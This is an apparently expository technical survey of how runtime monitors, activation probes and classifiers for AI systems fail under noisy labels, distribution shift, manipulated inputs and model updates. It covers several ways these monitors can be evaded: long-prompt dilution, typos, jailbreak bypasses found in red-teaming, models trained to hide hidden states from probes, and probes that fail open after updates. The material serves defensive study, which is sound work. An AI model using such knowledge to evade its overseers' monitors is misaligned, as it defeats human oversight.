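In *What Can We Monitor Over Unreliable Channels?*, Kauffman, Havelund and Fischmeister study when a rule is immune to such a corruption, meaning that the corruption never changes whether a sequence satisfies the rule. They show that a rule immune to a single corruption is immune to any number of the same kind. The table applies this idea to four simple rules.

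| Rule | Immune to repetition? | Immune to reordering? | Immune to loss? | Immune to substitution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An approval occurs at some point | yes | yes | no | no |
| No payment ever occurs | yes | yes | no | no |
| No payment occurs before approval | yes | no | no | no |
| At most one payment occurs | no | yes | no | no |

Reordering events doesn't affect the rule "an approval occurs at some point", but it can affect "no payment occurs before approval". If an approval came first but the monitor receives the payment first, it raises a false alarm. If the payment came first, the opposite swap hides a real violation. Repeating an event doesn't affect the second rule, but it can make one payment look like two and appear to break a limit of one payment.

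Substitution is the hardest corruption for a monitor to tolerate. Enough substitutions can turn any sequence into any other of the same length, so the only rules unaffected are those that ignore what the events are. Substitution is also the usual error for a learned detector. When the detector misses an approval, the step stays in the sequence but is recorded as "nothing" instead of "approval". A false detection records "approval" where there was none. Kauffman and colleagues conclude that monitors can check many of the most common properties over unreliable channels, but a network that misreads events is a harder case than a radio link that delays them.

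A rule that is not immune can still give some trustworthy verdicts, which Kauffman and colleagues define as verdicts guaranteed to be correct despite the corruption. Suppose a detector sometimes misses payments but never reports one that did not occur. Under the rule "no payment ever occurs", an alarm is trustworthy because a real payment must have occurred, but the absence of an alarm is not, because the detector may have missed a payment. Under the rule "no payment occurs before approval", neither verdict is trustworthy if the detector can also miss approvals, since a missed approval can cause a false alarm and a missed payment can hide a violation.

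The effect of a lost event also depends on whether the monitor is notified of the loss. *Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams* (2020) distinguishes losses that come with a count of the missing events from silent drops. In the earlier trace, if the monitor received a notice at step 3 that one event was missing, it could keep both "approved" and "not approved" as possible states and report "unknown" at the next payment instead of letting it pass. *Runtime Verification of Temporal Properties over Out-of-order Data Streams* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) uses a logic with a third truth value to reason soundly when messages are late or lost.

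A learned detector gives no such notice when it misses a withdrawal. If the monitor assumed that the detector might have missed a withdrawal before any given event, it would have to return "unknown" for every payment. To be useful, the monitor needs an estimate of when the detector is likely to be wrong, which shields with calibrated perception are meant to provide.

### Language models as event detectors

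For software agents, the event detector can be another language model. Li and colleagues tried this in Traffic Light, using OpenAI's GPT-4o to read images of the road without special training. It tracked the state nearly as well as the custom detector did.

Alamdari and colleagues tested language models more extensively as labelling functions for auditing agents' logs. They had several language models act as agents in three text-based environments: a logistics problem with 20 packages to deliver by truck, a cooking game and a science exercise with a thermometer. The agents had rules to follow. In the cooking game, for instance, an agent that took an item had to examine it in the next step.

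The researchers then compared ways of finding violations in the logs. In one, a language model read the log and the rules and judged which actions broke the rules. In another, the language model only labelled which propositions were true at each step, and the monitor with resets applied the temporal rules. They scored each approach over 40 runs against verdicts from the same monitor using exact labels, which purpose-built functions extracted from the environment's state.

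Combining a labelling model with a formal monitor gave the best results in all three environments, and even small labelling models used this way beat the largest models acting as judges. Giving a judge the true labels did not reliably help, which suggests that much of its difficulty lay in reasoning about time. These results are good evidence for dividing the work between a translator and a formal rule. The verdicts still depend on the labels, whose accuracy varied by environment.

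| Labelling model | Trucks | Cooking | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 77% | 87% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79% | 98% | 98% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 79% | 98% | 99% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 98% | 98% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78% | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% | 99% | 99% |

Alamdari and colleagues describe language models as highly effective labellers. That description fits the cooking and science results better than the truck results, where about one label in five was wrong. All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. But on the trucks, the larger models were only one or two percentage points more accurate than the smallest, so the main cause of the errors may be something other than model ability, such as propositions that are hard to judge from the text the labeller receives.

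Accuracy can also mislead when events are rare. If an approval occurs in one step out of 50, a labeller that always outputs "no approval" is 98% accurate but misses every approval. A monitor's designer needs separate rates for misses and false detections.

Even when accuracy per label is high, a long run of labels can still contain errors. If each label is correct with probability α, independently of the others, all n labels in the run are correct with probability αⁿ.

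| Accuracy per label | All 10 labels correct | All 50 labels correct | All 100 labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 8% | less than 0.01% | less than 0.01% |
| 87% | 25% | 0.1% | less than 0.01% |
| 98% | 82% | 36% | 13% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |

A run of 100 steps with five propositions needs 500 labels, and at 99% accuracy only 0.7% of such runs would have no errors. For a 95% chance of getting even 100 labels all correct, accuracy would have to be about 99.95%.

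These figures do not measure the chance of a wrong verdict, because many label errors are harmless. For example, once an approval moves the simple payment automaton to "satisfied", no later error can change its state. The strong audit results with imperfect labels also suggest that the monitor often reached the right verdict anyway.

The independence assumption is doubtful too. A language model that misinterprets a customer's phrase once will probably misinterpret it again. In an extreme case, a labeller with 98% accuracy might get every label wrong in 2% of runs and make no errors in the rest. Then 98% of 100-label runs would be free of errors, compared with 13% under independence. Dependence can make flawless runs much more common, but it also concentrates the errors in a few runs, where rerunning the same model is unlikely to correct them.

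Some events do not need a learned labeller. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* describes a system whose automata use only conditions that ordinary code can test, such as whether an agent has called a certain tool, whether an argument matches a pattern, or how many calls the agent has made. On four benchmarks, the system was competitive with language-model judges and learned classifiers, and as an online monitor it added far less delay to each call. A designer could take events from software records where they exist and use a language model only for events that appear only in conversation.

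## Unfamiliar and manipulated inputs

A translator's measured accuracy applies only to inputs like those in the test. A language model that labels 98% of steps correctly in one company's logs may do worse on another company's, because the customers and products are different. This difference between a translator's training or calibration data and the data it processes in use is called distribution shift. The model may do worse still under manipulation, in which someone chooses an input because the translator will get it wrong. For example, a customer might word a message so that the model reports an approval that nobody gave.

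Distribution shift is blind to the translator. Fog makes a camera network less accurate, but it doesn't form only around the pedestrians that the network is most likely to miss. Test results can therefore put a limit on the damage. Let e(x) be 1 if the translator gets input x wrong and 0 if it gets it right. If x has probability P(x) in the test, the average error rate is m = Σ P(x)e(x). Suppose x has probability Q(x) in use, and no input is more than k times as common in use as in the test. Then the error rate in use is

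Σ Q(x)e(x) ≤ k · Σ P(x)e(x) = km

For example, suppose a network gets 1% of test images wrong, and 5% of the test images show night scenes. A car that drives only at night meets those scenes 20 times as often, so its error rate is at most 20%. The bound is loose, and it does not cover conditions that the test left out, such as snow. But it does show why engineers should find out what conditions the system will meet and test on more of them.

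There is no such k for manipulated inputs. Someone who chooses the input can put all the probability on a single x that the translator gets wrong, and the error rate is then 100% however small m is. The system is protected by the difficulty of finding such an input, and m is a poor guide to how hard that is. Even blind guessing works eventually if the guesser can see the result. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting past the translator, the chance of at least one success would be 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300.

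### The Gemini probe study

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind examined both problems in their January 2026 study of probes that detect cyber-offensive requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Such requests are hard to detect because attackers and defenders ask similar questions. For instance, a request to explain how a past breach worked is usually legitimate.

The researchers deliberately left some kinds of input out of the training data. They also used only two kinds to choose the probe's threshold.

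| Kind of input | Used in training | Used to choose the threshold | Used in the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short everyday requests | yes | yes | yes |
| Short, legitimate security questions | yes | no | yes |
| Legitimate conversations about security | yes | no | yes |
| Long everyday requests | no | no | yes |
| Short attack requests | yes | yes | yes |
| Conversations that gradually turn harmful | yes | no | yes |
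| Long prompts that contain an attack request | no | no | yes |
| Attack requests disguised by known methods | no | no | yes |
| Attack requests disguised by another model | no | no | yes |

No prompt appeared in more than one split. The short attack requests had fewer than 10,000 tokens, while the long everyday requests averaged over 900,000 and were mostly computer code. When choosing the threshold, the researchers weighted a false alarm on an everyday request ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because real attacks are very rare. They weighted a false alarm on a legitimate security question less than half as heavily as a missed attack.

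### Averages and maxima over long text

The simplest probe in the study gives each token a score and averages the scores over the whole prompt. If xⱼ is the hidden state for token j, w is the list of weights the probe has learned, and n is the number of tokens, the result is

(1/n) · Σ w·xⱼ

A short harmful passage affects this average less as the prompt gets longer. In the invented example below, the passage has 100 tokens that score +4 each, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags any prompt with an average above 0.

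| Tokens in the prompt | Average score | Flagged by the average? | Highest score | Flagged by the maximum? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5 | yes | 4 | yes |
| 400 | 0.25 | yes | 4 | yes |
| 1,000 | −0.5 | no | 4 | yes |
| 900,000 | −0.999 | no | 4 | yes |

An attention probe uses a weighted average instead, with larger weights for tokens that look relevant. This only means that it takes a longer prompt to dilute the harmful tokens. Even if each harmful token had 150 times the weight of an ordinary one, the 100 harmful tokens would have less than 2% of the total weight in a prompt of 900,000 tokens.

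Kramár and colleagues therefore replaced the average with a maximum. Their MultiMax probe scores each token with several rules, called heads, and adds up the highest score from each head, so extra harmless text cannot lower the total.

When a probe scores a prompt by its highest-scoring token, extra text can raise the score and cause a false alarm. Suppose each ordinary token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring above the threshold. A benign prompt of 1,000 tokens has a 0.1% chance of causing a false alarm, but one of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance. The study found this effect. One probe that used a maximum missed none of the long attacks but flagged 44% of the long everyday requests, and another flagged 82%.

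The researchers chose a compromise design that computes a weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest of these averages. A single stray token has less influence because its neighbours offset it, while a harmful passage fills at least one window however long the prompt is.

### Error rates by type of shift

The table compares three probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read each prompt as text and classified it. The first five rows give the share of attacks that each classifier missed, and the last four give the share of benign inputs that it flagged.

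| Kind of input | Average probe | Attention probe | Selected window probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks (missed) | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks (missed) | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations that turn harmful (missed) | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Disguised by known methods (missed) | 70.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Disguised by another model (missed) | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
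| Short everyday requests (flagged) | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Long everyday requests (flagged) | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short security questions (flagged) | 11.4% | 10.1% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Security conversations (flagged) | 8.2% | 3.3% | 11.5% | 19.7% |

The window probe largely solved the problem of length without training on any long examples. An attention probe trained directly on long prompts performed similarly, missing 1.3% of long attacks, but cost 22 times as much to train.

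The results in the other rows are less encouraging. The window probe still missed a quarter of the conversations that turned harmful, even though its training data included such conversations. An operator who knew only that it missed 8.6% of short attacks would have expected far fewer misses. No classifier was best on every kind of input. Gemini caught more of the harmful conversations but also raised more false alarms on legitimate ones.

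The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. It generated about 2,500 probe designs, and the researchers kept two, both of which relied on maxima. The final one performed about as well as the window probe, so there may be little to gain from further changes to how a probe combines its token scores.

### Sending uncertain cases to a language model

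The prompts a probe misclassifies tend to score close to its threshold. Kramár and colleagues therefore combined the probe with a language model in a cascade with two thresholds. The cascade treats prompts that score below the lower threshold as benign and those above the upper one as harmful. It sends only the prompts in between to the language model, which makes the final decision.

When the cascade sent about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, its error rate was lower than that of either the probe or Gemini alone. It may seem odd that adding a cheap probe could improve on the language model, but the probe can be more reliable on the clear cases. Suppose the probe gets 1% of the clear cases and 20% of the unclear ones wrong, and the language model gets 2% of each wrong. With 8% of cases unclear, the error rates are:

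- Probe alone: 0.92 × 1% + 0.08 × 20% = 2.5%
- Language model alone: 2%
- Cascade: 0.92 × 1% + 0.08 × 2% = 1.1%

A probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model. One cascade had a lower test error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. But the exact ranking is uncertain because the error bars for most settings overlap and the researchers identified the best settings from the test results.

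Unlike Anthropic's two-stage filter, this cascade lets the probe flag a prompt on its own. It still misses any attack that the probe scores below the lower threshold, because the language model never receives it.

### Typos and new datasets

Much smaller changes can affect a probe that reads only one token. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta, to detect malicious prompts from the hidden state at the end of the user's message. They added about three ordinary typing errors to each test message, such as hitting a neighbouring key or ending a question with a full stop.

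The probe's AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.998 to 0.993. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, the share of malicious prompts it caught fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, so it missed more than five times as many. The language model could usually still interpret the messages. Another model judged the intent to be preserved in about 95% of the pairs it compared, which included some with much heavier errors.

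A typo changes the hidden state sharply at its position, but most of the effect disappears within about ten tokens. Probes that combined many tokens therefore lost at most half a percentage point when the errors were near the end of the message. With a typo in every second word, a probe that averaged over the whole message lost 17 points, while attention and maximum probes lost about 4.

The best fix for the single-token probe was to add a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the message and take the hidden state at the end of that text. This reduced the loss from 12 points to 0.6. Training the probe on messages with typos left a loss of 3.7 points, even though the engineers had anticipated this kind of error.

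Changing the dataset lowered the probes' performance more than the typos did. When David and colleagues trained probes on 28 of their 29 datasets and tested them on the remaining one, the AUROC fell from 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92, depending on the design. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports a similar weakness in mathematics, where standard probes trained on one set of problems had an AUROC of only 0.63 on another. Describing each hidden state relative to a set of reference examples raised this to 0.75, but on average the technique did not improve probes that detect unsafe content.

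A probe can still be useful outside the conditions of its training. *Legible Failures* (2026) tested probes that detect when a language model mixes up which items in its prompt belong together. The researchers fitted each probe once, then changed the vocabulary, the surrounding text or the amount of distracting material. On all six models, the probe detected errors better than the model's own confidence did under each of these changes. With two changes at once, it was still better on five of the six. However, the model's own confidence is a fairly weak baseline.

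### Rounding errors in the hidden states

Two runs of the same model on the same prompt can produce slightly different hidden states. Computers round the results of arithmetic, and the rounding depends on the number format and on how many requests the hardware processes together. A probe trained under one configuration therefore receives slightly different numbers under another.

Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured the effect with 768 probes on three language models. The probes classified film reviews as positive or negative and text messages as spam or not. For probes that used only the prompt, changing the configuration altered 0.076% of verdicts, about one in 1,300. The AUROC moved by at most 0.05 percentage points anywhere in the experiment, so the ranking of cases barely changed.

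Individual verdicts changed more often when the probe used text that the model had generated. At the twentieth generated token, 2.8% of verdicts differed between two runs. Rounding had sometimes changed which of two closely matched words the model chose next, and the text then continued differently. The changed verdicts came mostly from these differences in the probe's input, with 12.9% of verdicts changing where the texts differed and 0.15% where they matched.

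The changes went in both directions about equally often, so overall accuracy moved by only 0.3 points. But an investigator who reruns a conversation to find out why a monitor raised no alarm may get a different answer and a different verdict. Khatri recommends either using software that makes the generated text reproducible or running the saved text through the model again under fixed settings.

The experiment covered only two easy tasks and batches of at most 16 requests. Safety probes are used on harder cases and need very low false-positive rates, so more of their cases may lie close to the threshold.

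### Concept bottlenecks under image corruption

In a concept bottleneck model, a shift in the inputs can damage the explanation as well as the decision. Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, tested three such models on ImageNet (everyday images in 1,000 classes) and CUB (photographs of 200 bird species). All three models derived their concepts from an embedding computed by the same image network, CLIP. The researchers corrupted the images in ten ways, including blur, fog, noise and dead pixels, at five levels of severity. The table gives averages over the ten kinds of corruption at the harshest level.

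| Model | Dataset | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on corrupted images | Images whose top concept changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCBM | ImageNet | 70% | 27% | 91% |
| Label-free | ImageNet | 75% | 35% | 83% |
| Post-hoc | ImageNet | 72% | 32% | 82% |
| DCBM | CUB | 76% | 16% | 100% |
| Label-free | CUB | 75% | 23% | 94% |
| Post-hoc | CUB | 78% | 29% | 89% |

These failures are silent because the model still gives an answer and a list of concepts to explain it. Simple checks on the concept scores may not catch them. DCBM's scores for its 2,048 ImageNet concepts always add up to 1, so checking their total can't reveal a change. Their entropy, which measures how evenly the total is spread, also hardly changed.

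The damage is to the order of the concepts. In one image of a cockatoo, missing pixels reduced the top concept's score from 0.00066 to 0.00058, a large drop for a score that normally varies by only about 0.00003 between images. The final stage of the model measures scores in units of this variation, so the value it used fell from 4.4 to 1.6, and the model changed its answer to "American egret". The researchers detected the change in order by comparing each image with a clean copy, which a system in use would not have.

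Corruption affected some concepts more than others. For each model, the researchers removed the most affected concepts and retrained the final stage on clean images. Accuracy on images corrupted at medium severity rose by 0.7 to 1.3 points on ImageNet and by 1.8 to 9.5 points on CUB. Removing the same number of concepts at random never helped.

The study also included a classifier that used the CLIP embedding directly, without concepts. At medium severity on ImageNet, that classifier kept 71% of its clean accuracy and the label-free model kept 70%, so most of the accuracy gap between them predated the corruption. On CUB, the classifier kept 73%, while the bottleneck models kept between 46% and 65%. How much the concept layer reduces accuracy under corruption therefore depends heavily on the task and the design.

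### When a bottleneck helps

Earlier studies disagreed about whether concept bottlenecks make a model more or less robust. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpretable but Fragile?* that those studies measured different things. They compare a standard classifier with a bottleneck model built on the same kind of network, using generated images that they can alter in two ways. A geometric perturbation adds noise to the list of numbers from which the generator makes an image. A semantic perturbation switches named concepts, such as a bird's markings, on or off.

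Besides CUB, the researchers used RIVAL-10, which has ten easily distinguished classes and 18 concepts. The table shows the share of images for which each model's answer changed.

| Images and perturbation | Standard classifier | Bottleneck model |
|---|---|---|
| CUB, slight noise | 27.1% | 31.4% |
| CUB, moderate noise | 74.6% | 76.6% |
| CUB, one concept switched | 42.7% | 45.0% |
| CUB, five concepts switched | 77.7% | 80.1% |
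| RIVAL-10, moderate noise | 0% | 0% |
| RIVAL-10, ten concepts switched | 6.2% | 6.1% |
| RIVAL-10 plus five similar classes, moderate noise | 10.1% | 6.9% |

On CUB, the bottleneck model was slightly less stable throughout, though only the difference for five concepts was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. It did better when the researchers added classes to RIVAL-10 that closely resembled the existing ones, possibly because a bottleneck can discard details irrelevant to its concepts.

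The bottleneck model also held up better on CUB when an optimiser searched for damaging noise, but worse when the optimiser searched for damaging changes to the concepts. The named concepts give someone another place to interfere. All these results come from generated images on which the two models initially agreed, so they may not carry over to photographs.

### Who could manipulate a translator

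The main candidates for manipulating a translator's inputs are a user, a supplier of training data, and a model whose training rewards it for a low score from the monitor.

A user controls the input and can often see whether a request succeeded. Developers estimate the risk from manipulated inputs by paying people to try to defeat the system (red-teaming). The useful measure is how much effort a success takes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes such tests of Anthropic's filter. In over 1,700 hours of work on the final system, no tester found a universal bypass, meaning a single strategy that obtains detailed answers to all eight of the test's dangerous questions. The system flagged only 0.05% of real traffic, so it refused few ordinary requests.

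Tests of earlier versions show how few events such comparisons rest on. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries to the previous generation of classifiers, and two in 226,000 queries to an improved one. The rate fell by about half, but with only two discoveries in the improved system, the difference could easily be due to chance. The time testers took is some further evidence of improvement. They needed an average of 27 hours to find each of four universal bypasses of the older system, and 100 hours to find the only one of the improved system.

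A data supplier can affect the translator before anyone uses it. Park and colleagues (2025) introduced errors into the concept labels of training images. Accuracy fell, human corrections became less effective, and some concepts suffered far more than others. A hostile supplier could also aim the errors at a particular concept, which this study did not do. In a dataset with 112 concepts, every label for one concept could be wrong while 99% of all labels were right, so a buyer has to check the labels for each concept separately. Poisoned calibration data and hostile updates to the monitored model are further risks.

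If developers train a model to score well on its monitor, the model itself may learn to manipulate the monitor's inputs by producing hidden states that the probe does not recognise, while behaving as before. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites work by Gupta and Jenner (2025) in which monitors that judged single tokens became highly vulnerable under this kind of training, while probes that used attention or a maximum over many tokens remained robust.

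But a probe can also fail when the model hasn't learned to hide anything. *The Truth Was Never Gone* discusses a truth probe that had an AUROC of 0.374 on models instructed to deceive. An uninformative probe would score 0.5, so this one still had information but ranked cases in the wrong order more often than not. That would happen if the probe tracked the answer the instructions called for, which is the true answer in honest contexts but always the false one in a yes-or-no task with instructions to deceive. The probe would then be poorly grounded, and the model might still represent the truth as clearly as before.

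### What can be proved

For some designs, researchers can prove a limit on the effect of manipulation. *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (Chen and Zhao, 2025) studies a concept bottleneck model with two parts. A neural network, the translator, estimates the probability of each attribute in an image, such as a road sign's colour, shape and symbol. A probabilistic circuit, a structure that computes exact probabilities, then works out the most likely class from the attributes.

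Their first theorem considers an attacker who knows the network and can change the image by a limited amount. Let d be the total variation distance between the model's estimates before and after the change, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event. Then, averaged over images and with the worst permitted change to each,

d(class) ≤ d(all attributes together) ≤ d(attribute 1) + d(attribute 2) + …

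If the attacker can shift the estimates for colour by 0.05, shape by 0.02 and symbol by 0.10, the class probabilities shift by at most 0.17. The theorem assumes that the attributes are independent of each other once the image is known. It shows that the circuit never amplifies the translator's errors, but the guarantee weakens as those errors grow, and it gives no protection if the attacker can change the attribute estimates completely.

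Chen and Zhao improve on this by making the second part tolerate a few wrong attributes. Suppose a no-entry sign is red and circular with a slash, and every other sign differs from it in at least three attributes. If an attacker makes the network output "blue", the result still resembles a no-entry sign more than any other. In general, if any two classes differ in at least D attributes, the method is designed to tolerate r wrong ones, where

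r = (D − 1)/2, rounded down

D = 3 allows one wrong attribute and D = 5 allows two. In one test, the model had to add up five handwritten digits, with the permitted digit combinations restricted so that D was 5. An attack on one digit reduced the original circuit's accuracy to below 40%, while the new version's stayed above 80%.

A second theorem compares the guarantees for the two versions. It assumes that the translator is randomised and satisfies differential privacy, a condition that limits how much a small change in the image can alter the probability of any output. If the limit has strength ε and there are K attributes, the new version's class probabilities shift by at most

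α = e^(Kε) − 1

The bound for the original version is α multiplied by half the number of possible attribute combinations. With five digits, K = 5 and there are 100,000 combinations. If ε = 0.01, the new bound is about 0.05, while the old one is over 2,500, which is useless because a probability can't change by more than 1. Comparing guarantees does not prove that the original version always performs worse. Ordinary image networks also don't satisfy the privacy condition unless engineers build it in.

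The advantage shrank on real traffic signs. Every diamond-shaped sign in the data was white, and the network had apparently learned to use one of these attributes as evidence for the other. An attack on a single attribute could then make the network misjudge several at once, while the method could tolerate only one error. Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure. Training the network on manipulated images reduced the problem.

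Many safety rules don't allow this kind of tolerance. The scenes "pedestrian ahead" and "road clear" may differ in only one concept, so D = 1 and r = 0, which means a single wrong concept is enough to change the verdict.

### What remains unprotected

Randomised smoothing can also provide a guarantee. The system classifies many randomly altered copies of an input and takes the most common answer. If that answer wins by a wide enough margin, no change below a certain size can overturn it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues applied the method to changes in the concepts. On RIVAL-10, with each concept switched at random 10% of the time, the guarantee covered an average of 1.8 changed concepts for both the standard and the bottleneck model. On CUB, the average was below 0.01, so almost no image had a guarantee against even one changed concept.

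Such proofs also need a way to measure the size of a change. For an image, engineers can limit how much each pixel's value changes. But a user can completely reword a request to a language model without changing its meaning, and no simple measure of distance covers every possible rewording.

For language models, the evidence about manipulation is mixed and comes mostly from red-teaming. Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence, and they cite work suggesting that doing so may be impossible. Cunningham and colleagues had better results with their final system but accept that no defence is perfectly robust. Expert testers outside their main programme found universal bypasses of an earlier two-stage version, with substantial effort.

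Automation may change that effort. Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve to automate part of their red-teaming, with promising early results. Developers can use such tools to find weaknesses before release, but an attacker with similar tools could make far more attempts than the people in a paid test.

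## Updates to the model that a probe reads

Fine-tuning or replacing a model changes the hidden states that each prompt produces, so a probe's input can change even when users send the same prompts. If the operator keeps the old probe and threshold, they are monitoring the new model with a probe that nobody has tested on it.

Most of the probes in this section are linear. With h for the hidden state, w for the weights the probe has learned and b for a constant, the score is

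s = w·h + b

and the system flags the prompt if s reaches a threshold T. If an update changes the hidden state by δ, the score changes by w·δ. A change at right angles to w therefore has no effect on the score, however large it is, while a fairly small change along w can alter every verdict near the threshold.

If a model update shifts the probe's scores for harmful and benign prompts differently, the probe may rank the prompts less well, which would lower its AUROC. If the update shifts all the scores together, the ranking stays the same, but the threshold is in the wrong place.

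### Which updates damage the ranking

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested frozen probes on two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. The probes monitored four concepts: harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests the model should refuse. The twelve kinds of update included quantisation, which stores the model's numbers with fewer bits to make it cheaper to run, and fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights called an adapter. The developer can keep the adapter separate or merge it into the model. A variant called QLoRA trains the adapter on top of a quantised model.

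Duan trained five probes at each of six layers, which gave 2,520 usable combinations, or cells. A "big drop" is a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05.

| Kind of update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Big drops | AUROC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, INT8 or NF4 format | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantisation, weights only | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantisation, weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
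| LoRA, separate adapter | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged adapter | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Developers design quantisation, unlike fine-tuning, to preserve the model's behaviour, and it seems to leave the hidden states mostly unchanged too. Merged and separate adapters damaged almost exactly the same cells, so the damage comes from the change in the weights, not from how the software applies it. However, the cells share two models and four datasets, so the percentages may not hold for fine-tuning in general.

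The four monitors differed about as much as the updates did.

| Monitor | Big drops | Median fall in detection at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 57% | 6.7 points |
| Harmful requests | 36% | 10.0 points |
| High-stakes situations | 21% | 11.7 points |
| Requests to refuse | 8% | 3.3 points |

The refusal monitor held up best even though some of the updates retrained refusals. The personal-information monitor may have degraded partly because some updates retrained the model to rewrite text containing personal details. Duan also suggests that such a narrow concept may depend on directions in the hidden states that fine-tuning easily shifts. The high-stakes probe loses the most in the last column, but an operator who used AUROC alone to choose which probes to recheck would rank it third.

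In most cases the signal had moved but was still present. New probes that Duan trained on the updated models in 42 cells recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) likewise reports that new probes for truth made fewer errors on the post-trained versions of OLMo-3, an open model, than on its base version.

### Evidence that old probes keep working

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reports a more reassuring result. Tsatsos trained probes to detect unsafe requests on four base models, which had not yet been through chat training. He then applied each probe unchanged to two successors: the developer's chat model, and a "distilled" model trained on reasoning written by a stronger model. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt rotated by 17° to 35°, but AUROC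 on the original test set changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

Geometry explains part of this. If the direction that separates the classes turns by an angle θ, a probe aligned with the old direction still captures cos θ of the separation, or 87% at 30°. Based on the angles alone, probes on the distilled models would keep 82% to 86% of the separation, but they actually kept 88% to 98%.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Tsatsos used prompts from XSTest, a test set in which safe requests contain alarming words, such as a question about killing a computer process. Duan's refusal monitor, the one that rarely failed, used XSTest too. Tsatsos also chose the best layer for each probe, while Duan's figures pool six fixed layers.

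Neither study's AUROC figures can settle whether the old threshold still works.

### The same ranking at a different operating point

Suppose that a probe's scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), for benign prompts and N(3,1) for harmful ones. A threshold of 2.326 flags 1% of benign prompts and about 75% of harmful ones. The table shows how this threshold performs, if left unchanged, after several possible updates to the model.

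| Effect of the update on scores | AUROC | False-positive rate | Harmful prompts detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.983 | 1.0% | 75% |
| Every score falls by 0.5 | 0.983 | 0.24% | 57% |
| Every score rises by 0.5 | 0.983 | 3.4% | 88% |
| Every score is multiplied by 1.25 | 0.983 | 3.1% | 87% |
| Only harmful scores fall, by 0.4 | 0.967 | 1.0% | 61% |

In the second row, a benign prompt reaches the threshold only if it scored at least 2.826 before the update, and only 0.24% of benign prompts did. The mean harmful score is now 2.5, just above the threshold, so the probe misses 43% of harmful prompts, up from 25%. The AUROC is unchanged because the prompts are still in the same order. The last row shows roughly the effect a 30° rotation would have if it left benign scores unchanged.

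Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured such changes in 16 updates between public models of up to 9 billion parameters. For each update, they trained a probe for harmful prompts on the older model, set its threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, and then applied the probe and threshold unchanged to the newer model. They tested two of the updates on two datasets, for 18 cases in total. They say the probe "fails closed" if its false-positive rate at least doubles and "fails open" if the rate falls to half or less.

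Ten of the 18 cases failed closed, one failed open and seven stayed within the limits. The table shows seven of the 18 cases. Its second column gives averages over 1,000 random splits of the benign prompts.

| Update | False-positive rate compared with before | Harmful prompts detected | AUROC | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base to chat model | 17.4 times | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 | failed closed |
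| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat model | 6.8 times | 41% → 68% | 0.920 → 0.921 | failed closed |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to first fine-tuned version | 5.9 times | 71% → 90% | 0.973 → 0.976 | failed closed |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base models | 3.2 times | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 | failed closed |
| OLMo-2-7B, first to second fine-tuned version | 1.05 times | 83% → 84% | 0.986 → 0.986 | within limits |
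| Qwen2-7B to Qwen2.5-7B, both chat models | 1.03 times | 74% → 70% | 0.979 → 0.975 | within limits |
| Mistral-7B chat model, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 times | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 | failed open |

In the first row, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUROC fell by 0.0058, and it did not change by more than that in any of the 18 cases. The change in the last row is the most dangerous, because the probe went from missing about a quarter of harmful prompts to missing nearly two-thirds. The AUROC fell by so little that few engineers would investigate.

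Rounding differences don't explain these changes. Running the same Mistral model on two types of graphics processor changed the false-positive rate by less than 1% of its value.

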